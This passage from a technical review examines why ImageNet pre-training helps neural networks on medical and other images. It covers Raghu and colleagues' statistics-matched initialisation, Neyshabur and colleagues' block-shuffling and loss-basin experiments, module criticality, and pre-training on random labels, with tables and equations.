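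$$g(x,y)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{x^2+y^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\cos\big(2\pi f\,(x\cos\theta+y\sin\theta)\big)$$

The cosine makes stripes with frequency $f$ at angle $\theta$, and the exponential fades them out over a distance set by $\sigma$. Varying $f$, $\theta$ and $\sigma$ gives a full set of filters. With these filters in the first layer and random weights everywhere else, the network trained as fast as it did with the first layer from ImageNet.

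This is strong evidence about what the first layer contributes. The synthetic filters were grey, with the same pattern repeated for each colour, so the speed gain evidently didn't require ImageNet's colour blobs. It also didn't require any photographs, beyond the general knowledge that stripes are useful to detect. However, the researchers multiplied all the synthetic filters by a single number to match the size of the learned ones, so the filters did carry over a little of ImageNet's scale.

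The upper layers seem more replaceable. Raghu and colleagues copied ResNet-50 up to block 2, halved the number of channels in blocks 3 and 4, and gave those blocks random weights. This slimmer network trained as quickly and scored as well as the fully pre-trained one. The same slim network with no copied weights trained much more slowly.

The researchers also tried freezing the lower layers. Frozen ImageNet layers did much better than frozen random ones on the retinal images, but their advantage was smaller on the chest X-rays. ImageNet features are therefore informative about retinas, but they still need adapting, since fine-tuning on just 5,000 retinal images beat all the frozen networks. Raghu and colleagues also looked for the loss from fragile co-adaptation that Yosinski and colleagues had reported, but did not find it. They suspect that the upper layers have to change so much on a very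 different task that disrupting their co-adaptation does no harm.

### Random weights with the right scale

If feature reuse is mostly limited to the first few layers, something else may be contributing to the speed gain. Raghu and colleagues tested scale, using statistics-matched initialisation ("Mean Var init" in the paper). If layer $l$ has $n_l$ pre-trained weights $\tilde W^{(l)}_i$, they drew each new weight independently from a normal distribution:

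$$W^{(l)}_i\sim\mathcal N(\tilde\mu_l,\tilde\sigma_l^2),\qquad \tilde\mu_l=\frac{1}{n_l}\sum_{i=1}^{n_l}\tilde W^{(l)}_i,\qquad \tilde\sigma_l^2=\frac{1}{n_l}\sum_{i=1}^{n_l}\big(\tilde W^{(l)}_i-\tilde\mu_l\big)^2$$

A layer with a million weights thus passes on just two numbers.

ResNet-50 trained considerably faster from these weights than from ordinary random ones on the retinal images and on all of the five chest conditions except cardiomegaly. The effect was weaker in the small networks, probably because they are so shallow that a poor scale does little harm.

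Raghu and colleagues tested two variants to see whether matching more than the mean and variance would help. In one, they shuffled each layer's pre-trained weights, and in the other they drew new weights from the list of actual values. Both keep the full distribution, including any unusually large weights, but destroy every filter. Neither was noticeably faster than the simple version, so anything further that pre-trained weights contribute must depend on how they are arranged relative to each other. Raghu and colleagues suggest modelling the correlations between the weights. A later experiment, with random labels, examined their covariance.

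For the main experiments, the team reset batch normalisation's stored averages to neutral values. Copying ImageNet's values had helped object detectors, but here it gave the slowest training of the three options they tried.

### How much of the accuracy comes back

The curves in the paper are mostly about speed. An appendix table makes it possible to ask the same question about accuracy, because with fewer retinal images there is a larger gain to explain. These are the AUCs for ResNet-50, with dashes where Raghu and colleagues give no result:

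| Starting weights | 5,000 images | 10,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 92.2 | 93.3 | 95.3 | 95.9 |
| First layer pre-trained, rest random | 92.9 | – | – | – |
| Statistics-matched | – | 94.4 | 95.5 | 95.8 |
| Fully pre-trained | 94.6 | 94.8 | 95.7 | 96.0 |

With 10,000 images, full pre-training adds 1.5 points and matched statistics add 1.1, so scale alone recovers

$$\frac{94.4-93.3}{94.8-93.3}=\frac{1.1}{1.5}\approx 73\%$$

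of the accuracy gain. With 5,000 images, copying the first layer recovers

$$\frac{92.9-92.2}{94.6-92.2}=\frac{0.7}{2.4}\approx 29\%$$

The layer that saved the most training steps therefore does not account for most of the accuracy gain. The usual summary of this paper, that pre-training helps medical networks through their early layers, is true of the first layer much more for training speed than for accuracy.

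I would not rely heavily on either percentage, because the underlying differences are small. The two also come from different amounts of data, so they cannot be added or directly compared. Rounding alone means the 73% could be anything from 67% to 80%, and the table does not show how much repeated runs varied. At 50,000 images, the same calculation gives 50%. At 100,000, matched statistics scored slightly below ordinary random weights, but the whole gain was only 0.1 points, too little to divide. The unexplained 71% at 5,000 images might come from the scale of the later layers, their features, or both.

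### Matched statistics in other networks

Matched statistics can help only if the ordinary random weights have a worse scale. Those weights differ between networks and software libraries, so the benefit can also differ.

Romero, Interian and colleagues (2019), in *Targeted transfer learning to improve performance in small medical physics datasets*, tried the method on chest X-rays with 50 to 2,000 training images. They found no significant improvement over PyTorch's default random weights, and real ImageNet weights were clearly better than both. They argue that Raghu and colleagues' datasets were large enough to hide the value of features. Dataset size can't fully explain the different results, because in the appendix table the matched weights did best with the smallest dataset they were tried on. The difference in default weights may matter as much.

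*From Natural Images to Medical Scans* (Georgiou, Kakogeorgiou and Brüningk, 2026) reports a much later test, which had worse results. The researchers trained diffusion transformers, which generate images by removing noise step by step, to produce CT and MR scans. They measured quality by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike.

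| Network | Random | Statistics-matched | Pre-trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-L/16, which works on pixels | 41.27 | 62.64 | 32.34 |
| LightningDiT-XL/1, which works on compressed images | 19.05 | 51.45 | 16.43 |

ImageNet weights helped both networks, while random weights with matched statistics made both much worse than ordinary random weights did. This doesn't overturn the 2019 result, because generating scans is a different task from diagnosing them. But it does rule out the idea that the scale of pre-trained weights would benefit any network. In these transformers, the scale that suits trained weights seems to work poorly for random ones.

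### Too many weights for the task

Raghu and colleagues attribute much of what they saw to over-parameterisation, which means that the network has far more weights than the task needs. ResNet-50 was built for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. When there are only five classes, it can fit the data with small adjustments in many places, so its early layers hardly need to change. On this view, the lasting difference between pre-trained and randomly initialised ResNets is due more to spare capacity than to useful knowledge.

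They cite supporting evidence from *Are All Layers Created Equal?* by Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), who trained networks and then reset one layer at a time to its original random values, with no further training. In ResNet-152 on CIFAR-10, resetting one of the ordinary blocks raised the error from 8.54% to only 8.74% on average. In the smaller ResNet-50 on the harder ImageNet task, the error rose from 34.74% to 38.54%. Some layers in a network with spare capacity are therefore almost unused.

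The fit with Zhang and colleagues' results is imperfect, though. In the simpler networks they tested, the upper layers could be reset, but resetting the first layer did great damage. How far a layer had moved in training did not reliably indicate how much it mattered. The layers that barely moved in Raghu's study are at the bottom, where even a small change affects every layer above.

After the diffusion transformers were fine-tuned on medical scans, the first block had moved less from its ImageNet weights than the deeper blocks. Yet when Georgiou and colleagues put the original weights back, one block at a time, restoring the first block did by far the most harm, raising FID by about 170. A layer can therefore stay very close to its ImageNet weights and still depend on the small changes made during fine-tuning. This is a second reason to doubt similarity to the starting weights as evidence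 of feature reuse, since a layer can also stay near a random start, where it has no learned features to reuse.

There is also a different explanation for why weights stay put. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) describes a regime in which a network behaves like a straight-line approximation around its starting weights $w_0$:

$$f(x;w)\approx f(x;w_0)+\nabla_w f(x;w_0)\cdot(w-w_0)$$

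Training in this regime can fit the data while the weights hardly change. The paper attributes this less to the number of weights than to their scale, and shows that a small two-layer network enters the regime when its initial weights are large. If something similar happens in ResNet-50, then scale affects how close the weights stay to their initial values as well as how fast the network trains. None of these studies measured this effect in the medical networks. *Understanding Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging* (Raghu and Zhang, 2019) lists why large networks change less as an open question.

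In comments on the NeurIPS page for *Transfusion* (2019), a reviewer questioned the claim that larger networks change less, because small networks of different sizes had nearly the same values in two of the graphs. The reviewer found the reply convincing. Later measurements agree with the claim, at least within one family of networks. In the diffusion transformers, average movement fell steadily as the network grew from 131 million to 952 million weights.

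### Network size and untuned settings

Raghu and colleagues also use over-parameterisation to explain the accuracy gain on small datasets. With 5,000 retinal images, pre-training improved ResNet-50 by 2.4 points, but the smaller CBR-LargeT by only 0.3 and CBR-LargeW by 0.1. They conclude that pre-training helps largely because a big network is hard to train well on so few images.

Pre-training seems to have done more than remove ResNet-50's handicap of being too large. From random weights, ResNet-50 was worse than the small networks, at 92.2% against 93.6% for both. With pre-training it reached 94.6%, ahead of the best small network at 93.9%. Removing the handicap should only have let it catch up. The small networks may have gained little because they had learned little from ImageNet.

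On chest X-rays, by contrast, smaller networks tended to gain more from pre-training. In *CheXtransfer*, Ke, Ellsworth and colleagues (2021) trained 16 CNNs on CheXpert with and without ImageNet weights. Pre-training raised AUC by about 1.5 points on average, and the rank correlation between a network's gain and its number of weights was −0.72. MobileNetV2, the smallest, gained 4.0 points, while Inception-v4, one of the largest, lost 0.2. Four of the 16 did not benefit, and two of those were ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, which Raghu and colleagues had picked as their standard pair. Their finding held up, but it was partly due to which networks they happened to choose.

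Size may not be the cause here either. Most of the smallest networks belong to families that researchers designed by automated search on ImageNet, and within a family the gain hardly depended on size. Ke and colleagues also trained for only three passes through the data, so some of the 1.5 points may come from pre-trained networks learning faster, as with the detectors that He and colleagues trained briefly. Raghu and colleagues, by contrast, trained on the same X-rays with a schedule that was still lowering the learning rate at the 90th pass.

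Their own comparison has a related weakness, because they used standard settings without tuning them for each network and took the learning-rate schedule for the X-rays directly from ImageNet training. It's hard to say which starting point this favoured. A learning rate slightly wrong for random weights would exaggerate the benefit of pre-training, including any benefit of matched scale, while one too high for fine-tuning would destroy useful features early in training.

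Mustafa, Loh and colleagues (2021), in *Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging*, searched for good training settings for every network and task. Their smallest network was the size of ResNet-50, the largest that Raghu and colleagues had used. A network about 16 times larger, pre-trained on 300 million web images, beat an ordinary ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 by 1.2 points on CheXpert and by 5.3 points of accuracy on skin conditions. All the networks in this comparison were pre-trained, so it doesn't measure the gain over random weights, but it shows that a ResNet-50 is not so large that its size limits its accuracy on medical images.

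In the same study, networks pre-trained on more data changed more in their early layers and less in their late ones. Mustafa and colleagues tentatively suggest that these networks were reusing high-level features. This inference again relies on how little the weights moved, but comparing networks of the same design removes the most obvious way that network size could confound it.

Pre-training does not always give a near-zero gain on retinal images. In *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?*, Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues (2025) graded diabetic retinopathy on 143,669 images. In the 2019 experiments, the gain had almost vanished with fewer images than that. Yet the 2025 pre-trained networks averaged 67.1% accuracy over the five grades and an AUC of 91.3%, compared with 48.7% and 81.3% from random weights. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of pre-training,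 because the pre-trained average includes some networks that the team never trained from scratch, a few of them pre-trained on retinal images. But the accuracy gap is just as clear within a single design. An ordinary vision transformer reached 65.8% with pre-training and 41.8% without, while SwinV2-tiny, a smaller transformer that processes one region at a time, reached 69.6% and 55.6%.

Most of these networks were transformers, which may need pre-training more than CNNs do. The team also barely distorted the training images, which probably hurt the randomly initialised networks most, whereas Raghu and colleagues flipped the images and varied their colours. It is unclear from a single benchmark which difference matters more. Separating their effects requires testing several kinds of network on the same medical datasets, with a statistics-matched initialisation for each. A later group took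 this approach in response to Raghu and colleagues.

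## Shuffled images: what still transfers when the shapes are gone

Raghu and colleagues removed the features from pre-trained weights but kept the weights' scale. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) instead used unaltered pre-trained weights on target images whose shapes had been destroyed, so that the learned features would have little to recognise. Pre-training still sped up training, and it still gave a large accuracy gain on simple line drawings. Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that part of the benefit comes from "low-level statistics" of the data, but they did not run the control needed to tell whether it came from those statistics or from the scale of the weights.

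### Four targets, from photographs to doodles

Three of the four target datasets came from DomainNet, which contains images of the same 345 kinds of object, such as planes and cellos, in several visual styles. The "real" set contains photographs, "clipart" contains cartoon-like illustrations, and "quickdraw" contains doodles by players of an online drawing game. The fourth target was CheXpert, the chest X-ray collection that Raghu and colleagues had used. The team took 50,000 training images from each of the four datasets.

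They ranked the targets by eye, from most to least like ImageNet, as real, clipart, CheXpert and quickdraw. When a NeurIPS reviewer asked for a measurement to support this order, their reply cited the look of the images. Real and clipart images have colour and texture, X-rays have texture but no colour, and doodles have neither. This ranking is reasonable for appearance but not for content, because a doodle of a cello shows an everyday object and an X-ray of a lung does not.

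The researchers used a ResNet-50 without batch normalisation, so no averages stored from ImageNet could have contributed to the results. They replaced it with Fixup, which scales the random initial weights so that a deep network can train without normalisation. They also tried two learning rates for each starting point. This matters because the pre-trained networks did better with the lower rate, while on DomainNet the randomly initialised networks did much better with a rate five times as high.

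Pre-training sped up training and raised accuracy on all four targets, with the largest accuracy gain on real photographs. On the X-rays, it raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points across the five conditions. ResNet-50 did not benefit from pre-training in 2019 experiments on the same X-ray collection, but those experiments used more than four times as many images.

### Cutting up the pictures

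Neyshabur and colleagues cut each 224-by-224-pixel DomainNet image into equal square blocks and shuffled the blocks. They then trained models on the shuffled images, starting from either pre-trained or random weights. They used every block size that divides 224 exactly, from the whole image down to a single pixel.

Shuffling blocks of 112 pixels breaks up an object's outline but leaves most of its parts whole. Blocks of 28 pixels still contain textures and small details. At 7 pixels, a block is the same size as a filter in ResNet-50's first layer, so the filter crosses a block boundary at nearly every position. Shuffling single pixels preserves only the image's colours and the amount of each. In a final version, the researchers also let values move between the red, green and blue channels, which destroys the colours and leaves only the brightness values.

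This description of the smallest blocks assumes that each image is shuffled in its own random order. If all the images shared one order, each position in the shuffled image would always show the same place in the original, and a network could learn from that.

The team measured the benefit as a relative gain,

$$\text{relative gain}=100\times\frac{A_{\text{pre-trained}}-A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{pre-trained}}}$$

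where $A$ is test accuracy after training from each starting point. A gain of 50% means that the randomly initialised network was half as accurate as the pre-trained one.

| Block size (pixels) | Blocks per image | Real (%) | Clipart (%) | Quickdraw (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 (not shuffled) | 1 | 42 | 40 | 22 |
| 56 | 16 | 52 | 49 | 26 |
| 28 | 64 | 52 | 46 | 25 |
| 14 | 256 | 45 | 38 | 24 |
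| 7 | 1,024 | 31 | 29 | 20 |
| 4 | 3,136 | 12 | 22 | 23 |
| 2 | 12,544 | 3 | 23 | 30 |
| 1 | 50,176 | 9 | 22 | 69 |
| 1, channels mixed | – | 16 | 33 | 91 |

Accuracy fell for both starting points as the blocks shrank. On real photographs and clipart, the relative gain shrank too, as feature reuse predicts. But cutting a photograph into 256 pieces left the gain at 45%, slightly higher than for the whole image, and most of the fall came between 14 and 2 pixels. The relative gain therefore seems to depend little on recognising the overall arrangement of an object, and much more on patterns that fit within a block of about 14 pixels, such as textures and small details.

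On Quickdraw, by contrast, the gain from pre-training stayed between 18% and 26% at every block size from 224 down to 4 pixels, then rose steeply. With the channels mixed, the randomly initialised network had less than a tenth of the pre-trained network's accuracy.

A relative gain can be large even when both networks do badly. For example, accuracies of 2% and 1% give a gain of 50%. The team also switched off random cropping and flipping, which make little sense for shuffled images. This probably raised the relative gains by hurting the randomly initialised networks more than the pre-trained ones. In ordinary training on clipart, the pre-trained network reached 74.32% and the randomly initialised one 57.91%, a relative gain of 22%, compared with 40% for the unshuffled images in this experiment.

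Shuffling also creates an artificial straight edge at every cut, so some of the lost accuracy could come from these edges and not from the missing shapes. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) describes a control that draws the block boundaries from a shuffled image over the original.

The researchers measured training speed by averaging training accuracy over 100 epochs, so a network that fits its training images sooner scores higher. The pre-trained networks trained at roughly the same speed at every block size, while the randomly initialised ones slowed drastically as the blocks shrank, so the speed gain from pre-training grew. But training accuracy also counts images that a network has memorised. Since test accuracy fell while the pre-trained networks fitted their training images about as fast as before, they were probably memorising increasingly. The speed gain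 on the most scrambled images may therefore be largely an advantage in memorising them.

### Statistics of the images or of the weights

After a single-pixel shuffle, an image retains only its pixel values. Pre-training still helps, so Neyshabur and colleagues infer that it helps through the distribution of those values, which they call "low-level statistics." They seem to have been unsure of the name, since an earlier abstract of the paper has "high-level statistics" instead.

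On the NeurIPS page for *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020), one reviewer called the conclusion "not well supported". The researchers replied that the shuffle preserved only the set of pixel values, which broadly satisfied the reviewer.

I think the reviewer's original complaint was right. The reply identifies what remains in the target images after shuffling, but the benefit also depends on the pre-trained weights, which shuffling doesn't change. The network keeps its learned filters, the correlations between its weights, and the scale of every layer. A good scale could help a network train on any input, including scattered dots, without matching any property of the data.

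Testing this would have required also training on the same shuffled images from a statistics-matched initialisation, which had already sped up ResNet-50's training on medical images. Neyshabur and colleagues mention the earlier work on weight scaling but compare pre-trained weights only with ordinary random ones. So their experiment shows that pre-training can help when there are no shapes to recognise, but not whether the help comes from data statistics or weight statistics.

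The missing control matters more than usual here because the network uses Fixup, which lacks batch normalisation's correction for weight scale. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's responses, largely cancelling any change in the scale of its weights. Fixup gives the random weights a workable initial scale, but a scale that works for photographs may not be the best one for scrambled drawings.

The quickdraw results also fit poorly with the idea that shared pixel values explain the benefit. After single-pixel shuffling, the gain from pre-training was 69% on doodles and 9% on real photographs. If shared pixel values were the cause, the gain should have been larger on photographs, because doodles are mostly white with some dark lines and their pixel values are much less like ImageNet's. A more likely explanation is that randomly initialized networks had great difficulty training on scrambled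 doodles, and that pre-trained weights are easier to train on almost anything.

A mean and a variance are also a rather crude summary of a layer. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, make the general point that random and pre-trained weights differ in many ways at once, and they copy one property at a time. Any table of weights $W$ can be written as

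$$W=U\Sigma V^{\mathsf T}$$

where the columns of $V$ are the directions in the input to which the layer responds, the columns of $U$ are the corresponding directions in its output, and $\Sigma$ lists how strongly it amplifies each one. One control combines pre-trained directions with random strengths, and another does the reverse.

The control that copied the directions let the researchers reconstruct a layer's input from its output better than random weights did in 11 of 13 networks, while the control that copied the strengths tended to make reconstruction worse. This suggests that a future shuffling experiment should not treat "weight statistics" as a single thing, although the controls did not test transfer. Neyshabur and colleagues propose a similar experiment for future work, in which each layer starts from only its strongest directions and their strengths.

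Another option is to remove the shapes from the pre-training images instead of the target images, for instance by pre-training on random pixels. The network then cannot learn features of objects.

### Similar mistakes and similar features

The researchers also compared trained networks with each other, this time on ordinary images. If fine-tuned networks reuse the same ImageNet features, two of them should resemble each other more than two networks trained from random weights do.

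Neyshabur and colleagues first compared the networks' mistakes. On clipart, exactly one of two fine-tuned networks was right on 1,203 test images, compared with 1,631 for two networks trained from scratch. They take the lower number as a sign of similar features, but the fine-tuned networks also made far fewer mistakes in total. Of the images that at least one network in a pair got wrong, both networks were wrong on 72% in the fine-tuned pair and 77% in the scratch pair. After correcting for chance agreement, the pairs are almost equal, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 for the fine-tuned pair and 0.77 for the scratch pair (1 is perfect agreement).

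The X-ray results support the claim better. In all five conditions, the fine-tuned pair disagreed less often and shared a larger proportion of its mistakes, by about 2.5 to 6 percentage points.

The networks also made different kinds of mistakes. The images that only the fine-tuned network got wrong were usually ambiguous, while those that only the network trained from scratch got wrong were often easy.

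Next, they compared the layers' responses using CKA, where 1 is a perfect match. These are the similarities for the X-ray networks:

| Pair of networks | First layer | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fine-tuned | 0.671 | 0.823 | 0.605 | 0.409 | 0.163 |
| Fine-tuned and original ImageNet network | 0.623 | 0.459 | 0.290 | 0.188 | 0.045 |
| Fine-tuned and scratch | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.081 |
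| Two scratch | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.042 |

The fine-tuned networks stayed more similar to the original ImageNet network in their early layers than in their late ones, which agrees with the idea that early features are more general. By the last block, even two networks fine-tuned on the same X-rays had little in common. On clipart, similarity declined much less regularly with depth, and the last block was the most similar to the original network, at 0.501.

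The near-zero figures for the scratch networks are odd, because CKA worked well when Kornblith and colleagues compared networks with different random starts. It is unclear whether the missing batch normalisation, the X-rays or the way the team computed CKA explains the difference, so I would trust the trend in the first two rows more than the large gap between them and the others.

The distances between the networks' weights show a similar contrast. Each distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences between all corresponding weights in two networks.

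| Target | Two fine-tuned | Two scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 193 | 815 |
| Clipart | 178 | 822 |
| CheXpert | 200 | 255 |
| Quickdraw | 219 | 777 |

Some of this difference comes from the set-up, because the fine-tuned networks started from the same point and the scratch networks did not. The learning rate may also contribute, since higher rates tend to move weights further.

Distance is an unreliable guide to what a network does in any case. If a layer sets negative values to zero, then for any positive number $c$

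$$W_2\max(0,\,W_1x)=\frac{W_2}{c}\max(0,\,c\,W_1x)$$

so one can multiply one layer's weights by ten, divide the next layer's by ten, and get distant weights that compute exactly the same thing. The researchers' reply raises this problem, and argues that what matters is whether good networks connect the two sets of weights.

### Two networks in one basin

To test for such a connection, the team took two trained networks with weights $\Theta_A$ and $\Theta_B$ and mixed them in varying proportions:

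$$\Theta_\lambda=(1-\lambda)\,\Theta_A+\lambda\,\Theta_B,\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1$$

They tested each mixture without further training. There is no general reason for a mixture to work, because averaging the weights of two good networks can easily produce a useless one. In the definition that *BUMP* (2026) uses, the loss barrier is the worst loss along the line minus the average loss at its ends:

$$\text{barrier}=\max_{\lambda}\,L(\Theta_\lambda)-\tfrac12\big(L(\Theta_A)+L(\Theta_B)\big)$$

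Researchers often say that two networks with almost no barrier between them are in the same basin, meaning a valley in a landscape where height represents loss.

Two fine-tuned networks had no barrier between them, and some mixtures of the two were slightly better than either network. Networks trained from scratch had a clear barrier. Neyshabur and colleagues also define a basin more strictly, as a convex region where the loss is nearly constant inside and rises outside. Each fine-tuned pair shared a basin under this definition too. On real photographs, error within the shared basin averaged 21.1% and typically varied by no more than 0.4 points.

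Even networks fine-tuned on different targets seemed to share the same loss basin. When the researchers linearly interpolated between the weights of two networks, each fine-tuned on a different DomainNet style, performance rose in the middle.

A NeurIPS reviewer objected that the fine-tuned networks are much closer together than the scratch networks, so the shorter line between them may miss a barrier that a longer one would cross. In response, the team trained pairs of scratch networks, each pair from the same random weights, a control that Raghu and colleagues' comparison of layers lacks. The barriers were slightly smaller but still large, so a shared starting point is not enough to put two networks in the same basin. The control does not fully answer the objection, because it does not make the distances equal.

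Later research makes the barrier between scratch networks look less meaningful. The units in a layer have no natural order, so renumbering them and adjusting the next layer to match leaves the network's output unchanged. According to *BUMP*, earlier work found that reordering one network's units to match another's sometimes removed the barrier entirely. Two scratch networks may therefore have learned much the same features, with the units arranged in a different order.

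Sharing a basin also doesn't require ImageNet features. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) says researchers usually find low-loss lines either between networks whose units have been matched or between networks that shared the early part of their training. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) recounts that, after a shared start, separate runs on the same data can end up connected even if they see it in different orders. Pre-training may simply act as a very long shared start.

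There is some evidence that staying in the basin matters for accuracy. Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023), in *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, fine-tuned ResNet-50s on three other sets of everyday images and again found no significant barriers. When they tried to push networks out of the basin with longer training and higher learning rates, the networks that left lost the advantages of transfer. This suggests that the accuracy gain depends on something in the learned weights that training can destroy, though large steps could destroy a useful scale of the weights as well as useful features.

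However, no single basin is special. When Sadrtdinov and colleagues averaged the predictions of five networks on scene photographs, networks from separate pre-training runs scored 64.65%, and networks from the same run scored 62.23%. Networks from the same run are less varied, so combining them helps less.

*Flat oceans* (2026) found that networks trained further from the same checkpoint can have a low-loss line between them and still differ appreciably in their outputs, which fits the low similarity in the last block of the X-ray networks. Some later papers overstate the 2020 finding. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) presents it as a theorem about fine-tuned models, but it is an experimental result, and *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) warns that such connections do not always hold outside computer vision.

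### Rewinding one layer at a time

The team used the layer-resetting method of Zhang and colleagues to find out which layers matter. A layer is critical if resetting it alone severely reduces the network's performance. In a fine-tuned network, resetting a layer restores its ImageNet weights, which tests whether that layer needed to change for the new task.

Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019), in *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, had turned this into a graded measure. A module is one set of weights, usually a layer. Their method moves module $i$ part of the way back from its final weights $\theta_i^F$ to its starting weights $\theta_i^0$:

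$$\theta_i^\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_i^0+\alpha\,\theta_i^F$$

It then adds random noise of size $\sigma$ and checks that training error stays below a chosen limit. The criticality of the module is the smallest value of

$$\frac{\alpha^2\,\lVert\theta_i^F-\theta_i^0\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}$$

for which this holds, with $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ between 0 and 1. A module scores low if it can go most of the way back and tolerate a lot of noise, like a ball rolling along a wide valley. It scores high if the valley is narrow or ends early. In their experiments, architectures with a lower total over all modules generalised better to new images.

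To study transfer, Neyshabur and colleagues scaled the noise to the size of each module's weights and followed the path that training had taken. They found narrower valleys in modules closer to the output, and concluded that early layers hold more general features and late layers more specialised ones. Yosinski and colleagues had reached the same conclusion by freezing copied layers.

Rewinding gives weaker evidence for this than freezing does. The first layer of the X-ray network was critical, which is an exception to the trend at the layer that should be most general. The overall pattern also resembled the one in networks trained from random weights, except that the fine-tuned network's final classifier was critical too. If rewinding a layer affects performance about equally whether its initial weights were random or from ImageNet, the effect may depend more on the architecture than on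 reused features.

Shortcut connections are a likely reason. They carry a signal around a block as well as through it, so the network can still work when the block does little. Zhang and colleagues found that residual blocks that tolerated a return to their starting weights also tolerated new random ones. Resetting any one of the tolerant layers was harmless, but resetting all of them at once gave poor results. In each single-layer test, therefore, the rest of the trained network makes up for the damage.

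Another reviewer doubted the evidence that early layers are responsible for feature reuse. The researchers replied that they claimed only that early layers have more general features. This much weaker claim leaves open how much of the accuracy gain comes from layers at each depth.

### Stopping pre-training early

In the paper's last experiment, the team tested when the useful properties appear during pre-training. They saved the ImageNet network after each epoch, then fine-tuned from different saved versions, called checkpoints.

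The speed gain levelled off at around epoch 10 on all three DomainNet targets. The accuracy gain kept growing until around epoch 60 on real photographs and clipart. On quickdraw, it was much smaller and levelled off at around epoch 10.

This is probably the paper's best evidence that the two gains have different causes. The network becomes easy to train early in pre-training, but the accuracy gain takes much longer to develop and appears only on images that look fairly similar to ImageNet's. Features of objects and their parts are the obvious candidate for the accuracy gain. The easier training could come from edge filters, well-scaled weights or both, and fine-tuning from statistics-matched copies of the epoch-10 weights would have helped to separate their effects.

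ImageNet accuracy was a poor guide to which checkpoint to use. It jumped at epochs 30 and 60, when the researchers lowered the learning rate, but checkpoints from just before and just after a jump transferred about equally well. Transfer to real photographs and clipart instead improved during the long stretch before each jump, when ImageNet accuracy was barely rising.

Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can start from an earlier checkpoint without losing accuracy, and suggest that this becomes possible once pre-training enters its final basin. How early depends on the target data. About 10 epochs of pre-training were enough for doodles, but stopping there would have lowered accuracy on photographs.

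## Training on random labels: how image statistics enter the weights

A network can memorise random labels for a set of photographs. These labels carry no information about what the photographs show, so fitting them doesn't require recognising dogs or wheels. If the network then learns a new task faster than one starting from random weights, the speedup must come from the images or from a side effect of training.

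In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) found that networks pre-trained on random labels often learn faster afterwards. In a small CNN, they traced almost the whole gain to the covariance of the first-layer weights. Raghu and colleagues had matched only the mean and variance. In *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, Yu and Guth (2026) got a similar gain by pre-training on pure noise, from which the network could not have learned anything about photographs.

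### Faster training after memorising nonsense

Maennel and colleagues trained VGG16, an older CNN, on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, each randomly given one of five labels. They then trained it on 25,000 different CIFAR-10 images. It learned the second set faster than a network trained from scratch, whether the new labels were real or random, but with real labels its final test accuracy was lower than that network's.

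The random-label experiments used no data augmentation. Giving several distorted copies of an image the same label would teach the network which changes don't matter, which is a weak form of supervision.

The speed gain could come from larger weights alone. Training tends to enlarge the weights because the usual classification loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident, and larger weights can act like a higher learning rate. To remove this effect, Maennel and colleagues shrank each layer after pre-training until its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) returned to its starting value. They also replaced the classifier with a new random one. The gain remained in VGG16 and in smaller CNNs. They did not rescale ResNet-18, because its shortcut connections make it unclear how to do so without changing the network's predictions, so the ResNet-18 results are weaker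 evidence.

### Why the weights share the data's axes

To a first-layer filter, an image is a series of small patches. If $x$ is a patch written as a list of pixel values with average $\mu_x$, the covariance matrix

$$\Sigma_x=\mathbb E\big[(x-\mu_x)(x-\mu_x)^{\mathsf T}\big]$$

records how strongly each pair of values varies together. Its eigenvectors are the directions along which patches vary without correlation, and each eigenvalue is the variance along one of them. Natural patches vary far more in some directions than in others, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. For 5-by-5 patches from CIFAR-10, the largest eigenvalue is 12.3, the second is 1.45 and the twelfth is 0.096.

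A filter has one weight for each value in the patch, so the covariance matrix $\Sigma_w$ of a collection of filters is the same size as $\Sigma_x$. Maennel and colleagues call $\Sigma_w$ aligned with $\Sigma_x$ if every eigenvector of $\Sigma_x$ is also an eigenvector of $\Sigma_w$. Eigenvectors with equal variance in the data then also have equal variance in the weights.

Their Proposition 1 gives conditions under which training on random labels produces alignment. The inputs must be normally distributed with mean zero, and the labels must be independent of them. The initial weights must come from a distribution with no preferred direction. The first layer must be either fully connected or convolutional with independent, non-overlapping patches. Under these conditions, at any point in training, the first-layer weights average zero and their covariance is aligned with that of the data. The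 result holds for any later layers, learning rate and number of classes.

A case with two input values shows why. Let the first have variance 4 and the second variance 1, with no correlation between them:

$$x\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\right)$$

Now flip the sign of the first value in every input, and the sign of the first weight in every filter. The flipped data have the same distribution as before, and so do the flipped initial weights. The labels were random anyway. The product $w\cdot x=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ is also unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel, and the rest of the network sees the input only through such products. A training step has the form

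$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\sum_j\delta_j\,x_j$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\delta_j$ depends on input $j$ only through those products and its label. The flip leaves every $\delta_j$ alone and reverses the first value of every $x_j$, so the flipped weights take the flipped step.

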